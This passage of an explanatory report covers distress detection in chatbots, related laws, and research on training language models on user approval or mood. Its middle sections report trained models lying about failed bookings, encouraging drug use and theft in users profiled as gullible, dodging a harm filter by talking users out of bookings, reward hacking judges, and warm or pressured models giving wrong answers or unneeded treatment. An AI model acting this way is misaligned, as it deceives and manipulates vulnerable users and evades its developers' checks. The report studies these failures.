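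There is less evidence about culture. Readers who resembled the author did better, while telling the models about the author's background helped only slightly. But Li and colleagues recruited all their authors in the United States, and the speech recordings were all in English. Neither study shows how a company's detector will treat a user who expresses despair by complaining of headaches, or one whose language has a polite phrase that sounds desperate in translation.

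None of these tests uses inputs chosen to fool the program. A small change to an image, recording or sentence, sometimes one a person would not notice, can change a neural network's answer. A recogniser that does well on ordinary messages may therefore do much worse when someone searches for messages it gets wrong.

### Rare distress, false alarms and pretence

Distress severe enough to need intervention is rare among a chatbot's users, so flags are less reliable than the detector's accuracy suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That category is narrower than acute distress, and the estimate depends on a detector that misses people who hide their plans, but it gives a realistic order of magnitude.

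Suppose, then, that 0.15 per cent of a million users are in acute distress, which is 1,500 people, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them, or 1,350. If it also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other 998,500, it flags 9,985 people by mistake. The share of flags that are true is

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12 per cent

The table varies the false-alarm rate and adds people who feign distress. Their share of all users, 0.1 per cent, is invented. The detector flags 90 per cent of them as well, because they write the same things as distressed people.

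| Case | True flags | Mistaken flags | Feigned flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, nobody feigns | 1,350 | 9,985 | 0 | 12% |
| 1% false alarms, 0.1% of users feign | 1,350 | 9,975 | 900 | 11% |
| 0.01% false alarms, nobody feigns | 1,350 | 100 | 0 | 93% |
| 0.01% false alarms, 0.1% of users feign | 1,350 | 100 | 900 | 57% |
| Every display recognised, no mistakes, 0.1% of users feign | 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 | 60% |

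Feigned distress causes few of a crude detector's wrong flags, because mistakes about people who aren't pretending far outnumber it. Once the detector is a hundred times better at avoiding such mistakes, feigned distress accounts for nine in ten wrong flags. At that point 57 per cent of flags are true, and recognising displays perfectly would raise this only to 60 per cent. Further improvement would require evidence outside the display, or giving people less reason to pretend. How many people pretend will depend on what a flag gets them, since a helpline number is worth much less to a fraudster than a waived fee.

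The false-alarm rate also means little unless one knows what it counts. If a detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of *messages*, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 messages a week has an almost 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged that week. A rate that seems to belong in the table's third row would therefore put the company in the first.

OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off, writing that a system which finds a useful share of unsafe conversations has to tolerate some false positives. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more people in danger. No threshold can detect distress in people who give no sign of it. If 500 of the 1,500 distressed users hid how they felt, the same detector would catch 900 of the remaining 1,000 and miss 600 people in total. Its developer, who can test it only on visible cases, would still measure a catch rate of 90 per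 cent.

### Detection in ChatGPT

OpenAI has built distress detection into ChatGPT in stages. In September 2025 it began to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A routing mistake does little harm, since the user only gets an answer from a different model.

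*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that extends to adults the kind of alerts OpenAI already offered parents about linked teenage accounts. A user can nominate one adult, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message without any of the chat.

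Human review makes sense given the numbers above. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, reviewers would have to look at 11,335 cases per million users to find 1,350 real ones, which is laborious but spares nearly 10,000 families a needless scare. Review would help less against pretence, because reviewers who see only the typed words face the same problem as the software. Warning the user respects her choice, but if she doesn't want her brother to know, she can also learn from the warning which subjects to avoid. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing, and it gives no error rates in its announcement.

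### Laws that require detection

New York was the first American state to require such safeguards of AI companions. Its law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's followed on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm in what a user expresses, and for referring the user to a crisis service. Operators face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law mentions programs that read emotion from voices, faces, gait or bodily signals only in its definition of a companion, and does not require anyone to use them.

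To meet the definition, a companion must also remember past sessions, sustain a dialogue about personal matters and ask emotional questions unprompted. A chatbot that never asks such questions could fall outside it. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. It also requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

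From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. In the example above, where 1,500 people are in distress and nobody feigns it, one company would report 11,335 referrals and another 1,450, purely because their false-alarm rates differ. The figures will be hard to compare unless operators measure in the same way. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but gives no guidance on which methods qualify (Daily Journal, *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed further child-safety bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

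China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must detect emotional distress. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, it must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration.

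This duty applies to everyone on a covered service, whereas OpenAI's users choose whether to have a trusted contact. The text does not require a person to review the case before the provider calls the family. A provider that relied on a detector like the one in the table's first row would needlessly alarm about seven families for each one it was right to call. The word "clearly" should reduce false alarms, but it would also lead providers to miss people whose signs are ambiguous. The rules also require a provider's safety assessments to examine how it identifies users in extreme states.

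Other articles prohibit providers from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent, and from making dependence a goal of the service. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which could make it harder to turn users' distress into a reward. The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone's health has suffered, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

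### Limits on emotion inference in the European Union

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. People in these settings have little power to refuse such systems. Under the ban, an employer may not, for example, use cameras to find out which call-centre workers are unhappy. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same shortcomings that Barrett and her colleagues had identified in research on faces.

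Amendments to the EU AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 and kept the category of prohibited practices (law firm Heuking, 2026). From 2 December 2026, they also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Emotion recognition outside work and education is mostly legal but counts as high-risk. The amendments postponed the duties attached to high-risk status from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

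Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text. A school therefore may not use a webcam to judge whether a pupil is miserable, but the ban does not stop a chatbot from inferring this from what she types.

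## What happens when language models are trained on users' approval or mood

A program's estimate of a user's mood can be used as a training reward as well as a warning sign. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people, using rewards based on signs of positive sentiment, laughter and other cues in what those people typed. Later experiments have mostly replaced the people with a second language model that plays the user. This makes it affordable to run thousands of conversations, including some that would be unethical to hold with real patients.

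### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first controlled demonstration of manufacture by a language model trained on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all of their tasks. In most tasks, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

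The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings and covered four kinds of task.

| Task | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft, and gives higher ratings for approval | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
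| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it if he does | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals his opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinions |

The training method could reinforce a slightly more indulgent reply only after the model happened to produce one. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to hide it.

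Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from feedback tampering, because the model exploits weaknesses that users already have and doesn't need to change what they value. The model still manufactures the approval, though. When it falsely tells a user that his flight is booked, he gives a sincere thumbs-up because he believes the lie.

### Singling out the gameable users

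Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking probably don't want encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore reran the therapy task with a mix of users. Some were gameable, meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, and the rest gave higher ratings to sound advice. Gameable users had short profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles suggested independence. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group, and it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

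A chatbot can raise its average rating by encouraging only the users who are gameable. Suppose these users, 2% of the total, give encouragement a 9 and caution a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and caution an 8. The honest chatbot, which cautions everybody, averages 7.90, and one that encourages everybody averages 2.14. One that encourages only the gameable users and cautions the rest averages 8.02. That is only 0.12 points above the honest chatbot, so a company that watched average satisfaction would hardly notice the difference.

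The original profiles may have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers also tried arbitrary profiles, with half the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit gameable users faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first prompted more cautious responses. In another version, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the model could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever a user is more likely than not to be gameable, so a model that is unsure will sometimes harm people who never rewarded it for doing so.

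A companion app that remembers its users can draw on far more information about them than a favourite colour. Ordinary safety tests may also miss the problem, because they don't contain the details that set off the harmful behaviour. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and the scores didn't change at all when 2 per cent of users were gameable.

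Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. One simulated user, a restaurant owner, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was thinking of taking some to get through the week. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that it should make him feel worthy and hopeful and keep him coming back, and it told him to take the drug. It urged him not to when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress. In its reasoning for harmful replies, the model almost always cited the user's wellbeing, so a developer who checked that reasoning for signs of care would find many. However, the prompt pressed the model hard to justify itself, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply.

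### Fixes that backfired

The first fix was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy task. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer but remained about as harmful to gameable users.

The second was a filter that used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and veto its use in training if needed. The researchers tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best on all the tasks.

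In the booking task, the filter had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions described hiding such errors from the user as deception. It stopped the model from learning to lie about them, but it was much worse at detecting replies that steered the user away from booking, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model learned to give those replies instead, which still avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error.

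Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics tasks. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the ratings on the borderline ones that remained still pushed the model toward harm. After training on these conversations, the model produced clearly harmful replies.

### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show that rewarding high ratings can be enough to make a model lie about bookings and look for gullible people, without anyone telling it to. Problematic behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one model. All of these models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. A newer model's safety training might hold up better, or the model might be better at finding users it can exploit.

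The experiments don't show how many real users would be affected, because the researchers chose the 2 per cent figure as a setting and did not estimate it from any population. They also wrote the instructions for how simulated users gave ratings. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice task the harmful choice led to a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that some real people plausibly do rate this way, because they like agreement, give their rating before the consequences arrive, or can't see what the chatbot has done. Even a sensible customer would thank a chatbot for a booking that didn't exist if they couldn't see that it had failed.

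Some support comes from experiments with people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the evaluators were not users seeking help with their own lives.

The main experiments also used very short conversations, rewarding the model over one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. The results are therefore good evidence about quick ways of winning approval but tell us almost nothing about slower ones, such as upsetting a user over several days in order to console her.

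### Rewarding the user's final mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) replaced the thumbs-up with an emotion score. The simulated user, played by the model DeepSeek-V3, had a personality, a problem and a hidden wish about how the conversation should go. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how this person would feel and updated the score, which ranged from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100.

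Training with this level reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76 to 9 per cent, and the trained model lost little of its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

But the benchmark used the same kind of simulated user as the training, and by default the same model played that user in both. The 100 test scenarios were new, so the chatbot had not memorised its answers, but it had trained with the simulator on 500 others. The result shows that it learned to raise this simulator's emotion scores. Wang and colleagues call the scores "verifiable" because each change follows from the simulator's written reasoning, though nobody can use that reasoning to verify how a person would have felt.

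The paper also notes that scores from the simulator correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships. This is a reason to trust the simulator for comparing chatbots that weren't trained on its scores. But the correlation can break down once a chatbot is trained to raise those scores, just as exam results can become a worse measure of learning when a school pays teachers based on them.

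Two other results suggest that the scores depend heavily on the simulator. In casual conversation, the trained model improved from 37.8 to 62.1, a much smaller gain than on the support benchmark. It scored 59.6 on a stricter version of that benchmark, where users did not state their wishes and cheered up only if a reply addressed them. The ordinary simulated users had responded well to 52.4 per cent of a set of sample replies, and the stricter ones to 33.1 per cent. Some of the original 79.2 may therefore reflect users who are easy to please, though it is hard to judge how much without a strict score for the untrained model. Training on the stricter users produced a model that did worse on both versions, probably because a model early in training earned too little reward from them to learn much.

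The hidden wishes matter more for sycophancy. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted the chatbot to agree that she was not at fault, and in another 57 she wanted sincere praise for what she had done. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the chatbot could earn a high reward by telling the user what she wanted to hear, whether or not she deserved it. Flattering everyone would not have worked, because in 132 other scenarios the user wanted criticism of the underlying problem or help with examining her own part in it. A chatbot would earn more reward by working out which users wanted absolution, which is close to the skill that the model in the therapy task used on its gameable users.

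During training, praise and replies labelled "deep empathy" became more common, while advice stayed rare. The deep-empathy label covers stories about the supporter's own life, which a chatbot can only invent. Wang and colleagues found that the model wasn't earning reward simply by writing more. That rules out one crude form of reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out undeserved praise or made-up stories.

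### Accurate judges that a chatbot could still fool

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran into reward hacking while training an AI companion at NatureSelect, the company developing it. In *Echo-N1*, they object to letting one model both play the user and score the conversation. In their evaluation, a separate model does the scoring, and the model playing the user doesn't know the scoring criteria.

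The researchers wanted the companion to sound human and show empathy, and used a separate judge for each. To judge whether it sounded human, they initially asked existing language models whether a reply came from a person or a machine, and rewarded the companion when the answer was "a person". The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. The researchers collected these strange replies as a set of hard examples and tested several judges on them, with random guessing expected to be right half the time.

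| Judge of human-likeness | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Specially trained, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Specially trained, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Despite its better figures, the judge that sees only the reply failed badly in training, because the companion learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the conversation's topic. Zhang and colleagues used the judge that saw the conversation, which missed most of the hard examples but worked better as a reward. The hard examples were tricks that had worked on earlier judges. A new judge may have different weaknesses, which the companion finds only when it starts to train against that judge.

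The empathy judges followed the same pattern. WorldPM, a model that scores each reply with a single number, picked the better of two replies in 98.0 per cent of test cases. The team's own judge, which reasons in words before it decides, scored 93.3 per cent on a stricter test that required the right choice with the two replies in either order. When WorldPM supplied the reward, the companion's replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few steps. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer, and it had learned to favour length itself. With the team's own judge, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not grow in this way.

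Some changes made WorldPM harder to exploit. Rewarding the companion only for beating a good reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. An all-or-nothing reward also delayed it, compared with a reward proportional to the estimated chance that the reply was better. But a developer who stopped at 3,500 samples would have concluded that the reference answers had solved the problem.

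The team also changed how it trained its own judge. It multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning, so a correct verdict with poor reasoning earned little. Without the reasoning score, the judge also hacked its reward, soon reaching a high reward and then becoming less accurate on examples it had not trained on.

Extreme length and bizarre wording are easy to notice, but an AI companion that learned to encourage a lonely user's dependence could sound natural while doing it.

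### Rewarding change

Under a level reward, even a clumsy reply scores well late in a conversation that has gone well. Researchers at the same company addressed this in *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which rewards the change that each reply brings about. A judge describes the simulated user by three numbers, x, y and z, for how far the user still needs understanding, emotional comfort and encouragement to act. All three are zero when the user needs nothing more. The distance from that point is

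φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it. If a user starts at (3, 4, 0), the distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the second need brings her to (3, 0, 0), at a distance of 3, and earns 2. A reply that undoes this loses 2. In comparisons on three benchmarks, this improvement reward trained better models than the distance alone.

MICA counts falls in the user's state as well as rises, so upsetting and then consoling someone within one conversation gains the model nothing. It credits each reply with the immediate change and with later changes, which count for 5 per cent less with every turn. If one reply lowers the user's state by 2 units and the next restores it, the first earns −2 immediately and −2 + 0.95 × 2 = −0.1 in total, so training should discourage it. The gap between sessions remains, since every training conversation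 starts from a fresh scenario.

Training with MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, the benchmark from which the team built its training environment, but only from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence. EMPA normally uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the user and act as judge, whereas the training used a Qwen model, so the test is less circular than RLVER's. However, EMPA and the training environment still define need in the same way. Training with three different judges changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, which suggests that the method does not depend on one judge's quirks. This is weak evidence because all three judges are language models.

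*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores the intensity of the user's negative emotion and the state of the user's relationship with the chatbot. Each scenario sets a starting point, a realistic success and a clear failure. For example, if negative emotion starts at 75 and success is 30, a user who ends at 48 has covered 27 of the 45 points, which scores 0.6. If the relationship starts at 15 and success is 50, a final value of 29 scores 0.4. The average is 0.5, reported as +50. Going beyond success adds nothing to the score, and a conversation that leaves the user worse off scores below zero.

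This final score doesn't depend on how the user's state changed along the way. But during training, each reply also gets credit for the change that followed it, minus the average change for the conversation. If three replies move a user's state by −30, +50 and +10, the average is 10, and the credits are −40, +40 and 0. The hurtful reply gets negative credit even though the conversation ended well. The credits always sum to zero, so a chatbot can't raise its total by creating extra ups and downs.

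The two scoring rules therefore remove one incentive for manufacture. Neither team's main results include a direct test for it, such as a count of how often a trained model made users feel worse before comforting them, or led them to stop mentioning what was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested their model on a simulator it had not trained with. Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with the training simulator and from −23.7 to +16.6 with the new one, so about nine-tenths of the gain carried over. This is better evidence than RLVER's main result. The losses were largest in scenes of comfort and rapport, where the two simulators may score warmth differently. Each simulator also favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max ranked itself third of 15 existing models, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked it eleventh. The rankings agreed fairly well with more than 4,000 human judgements, but those judgements covered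 the existing models, not the newly trained ones.

All 15 models scored below zero in scenes where a user pushed against a limit that the chatbot was supposed to keep, meaning that on average the user ended up more upset, less trusting or both. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score in these scenes from −21.4 to +0.2. The score measures only the user's emotion and the relationship, not whether the chatbot kept the limit. Giving in would presumably improve both, so the higher score may not be progress against hijacking. The target for success is modest because a refusal usually leaves some disappointment. This caps the reward a chatbot can get by giving in, but giving in can still increase it.

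Rewarding something besides the user's mood is one way to reduce a system's incentive to exploit that mood. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system that helps users complete practical tasks. At each turn, a simulator predicted the user's next emotion after each of several possible replies and scored it as 1, 0 or −1. A reply earned reward if it scored better than the alternatives, and the system earned a separate reward if the task succeeded. Overall, training with emotion improved task success and users' sentiment, but had mixed effects on the accuracy of what the system expressed.

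A second reward of this kind would have penalized lying by the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, if a program had checked the booking record instead of relying only on the customer's answer. The same check isn't possible for emotional support, which has no such record.

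## Whether displays of distress change what language models do

A chatbot receives no reward for cheering people up during ordinary use, but people can still manipulate it if sad or frightened messages change what it does. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether such messages have an effect, using factual questions, demands for medical treatment, a court case and charity appeals. The results depend heavily on the model.

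### Warmer models and sadder users

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer also makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make the chatbot's 3,667 replies warmer by adding empathy, validation and informal language without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. This training uses examples and no reward, so any harm it does cannot be reward hacking.

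The original and warm versions answered the same questions from four sets. Three sets had 500 questions each, and the one on conspiracy theories had 125. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets.

| Question set | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

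Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and question sets. The original models answered between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrongly, depending on the set, so the relative increase is about 60 per cent. The figure in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the original models and the less accurate warm versions widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no clear difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

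Some questions also included a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. With a wrong belief in the question, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. With an emotion as well, the gap was 12.1 points, against 6.8 for plain questions. (The 6.8 is the simple average of the figures in the table, without the adjustment that gives 7.43.)

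The researchers checked whether retraining itself, rather than warmth, had made the models less accurate. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points. In the most convincing check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Across the conditions, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they were significantly lower than the warm versions' in 79 per cent of comparisons. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

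Warm and original versions refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who tested a warm companion only for such refusals would find no problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some rewrites may have made the facts less clear, though the cold rewrites carried a similar risk. All five models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training may avoid the problem. Factual questions that include a personal disclosure may be rare in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

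The experiment shows that a display of sadness can change a model's output. Its main limitation as evidence about hijacking is that the sad users gained nothing and got worse answers to their questions. A fraudster would profit only if he had some use for the model's agreement. The result also matters to developers who give an AI a caring character instead of rewarding it for users' moods, because such warmth training can make the AI easier to sway.

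### Patients who keep asking

In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 language models each played an emergency doctor facing a patient who had something to gain by demanding unnecessary care. One of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played the patient in every conversation and kept insisting when refused. The patient wanted opioids for a three-day-old back strain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, all of which medical guidelines advise against. The models playing the doctor were given the relevant guideline and told to show empathy.

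Each conversation lasted ten exchanges, and the patient used one type of appeal throughout. Each model had 75 conversations, covering three complaints and five appeals with five repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,425 across all models. A panel of three models, again including Gemini 2.5 Flash, voted on whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel on this point.

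Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did, and the other 16 models fell in between. Newer models did not reliably give in less often. GPT-5 Mini gave in 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for the older GPT-4.1 Nano. Across all models, patients got the scan in 44.0 per cent of conversations, the antibiotics in 37.9 per cent and the opioids in 27.2 per cent. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52 per cent of requests for scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to vivid dangers such as addiction than to the slower harms of unnecessary scans, but they did not test this.

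The type of appeal made little difference.

| Appeal | Gave in, all requests | Gave in, opioids only |
|---|---|---|
| Citing supposed studies | 39.3% | 34.7% |
| Expressing fear | 36.1% | 22.1% |
| Mentioning friends or other doctors | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| Insisting and challenging the doctor | 35.4% | 31.6% |
| Treating the matter as already settled | 35.1% | 23.2% |

Fear is the only one of these appeals that is mainly a display of distress, and overall it worked no better than the others. It may have worked better when it suited the request. Frightened patients got a scan in 50.5 per cent of conversations, perhaps because a scan, unlike a painkiller, can answer the question "What if it's a brain tumor?" But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between appeals, and the scan figure comes from only 95 conversations.

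A more serious gap is that the design included no patient who asked calmly and accepted the answer. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 36.1 per cent is due to fear, because some models might have ordered the scan for anyone who asked politely. Pressure clearly mattered in at least one conversation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cited the evidence against a scan but ordered one by the third round.

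The patient was also a language model instructed never to give up, and real patients may be more inventive or more easily reassured. The doctors worked alone, but in most hospitals a human clinician would make the final decision.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20 models and 600 five-turn dialogues. Under repeated pressure from patients, models frequently shifted towards unsafe agreement, though how often varied considerably between models. Some of these patients were resisting care rather than demanding it. If a chatbot gives in to a frightened man with chest pain who begs not to go to hospital, he gets too little treatment instead of too much.

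### A judge that ignored sympathy

Some models don't respond to a sympathetic story. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the professional judges did the opposite and let sympathy influence them. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

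This is evidence against any general claim that sympathy sways language models, but it comes from one case and one model from 2024. The experiment also differs from SycoEval-EM in ways that probably matter. GPT-4o only read a description of the defendant, who never spoke to it. Like GPT-4o, the doctors in SycoEval-EM had a clear rule to follow, but many abandoned it during ten rounds of pleading. A fair comparison would need either a defendant who could plead with the judge or a doctor who only read about the patient's fear in a case file.

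In an April 2026 lecture, Posner raised the question of whether ignoring sympathy makes for a better judge, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He described another experiment, in which AI models applied without error the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a case, while human judges were inconsistent. But he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" and thought such rigidity might be a weakness.

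### One named child or millions of hungry people

Charity experiments are closer to the airline's problem with its fee waivers, because the model has a limited sum to give away. People sometimes give more to one victim with a name and a story than to a large group in the same trouble, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The effect is small in humans, and a recent large replication did not find it.

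*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models for the effect in ten experiments with nearly 52,000 trials. In the basic experiment, the model read about either a particular child or millions of people short of food, and decided how much of an imaginary five dollars to donate. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the group. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the donations) was 0.22, compared with about 0.10 for single victims in a review of human studies.

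That average hides large differences between models, some of which favoured the group.

| Model | Given to the child | Given to the group | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

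Raiyan argues that training models to be helpful amplifies the effect, based mainly on a comparison between the two versions of Llama 3 70B. The base version has learned only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version was also trained to act as an assistant. The tuned version's d is nearly three times as large, but mostly because its donations varied less. The named child's advantage grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents, so the comparison is weak evidence that tuning made the model more partial to individual victims.

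Instructing the models to reason step by step raised the child's advantage from 17 cents to 42. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence in a model's reasoning makes another more likely, but did not analyse the reasoning. Instructing the models to reason about lives saved per dollar removed the effect. Explaining the effect to them beforehand widened the gap, because they gave the named victim as much as before but gave the group 18 cents less.

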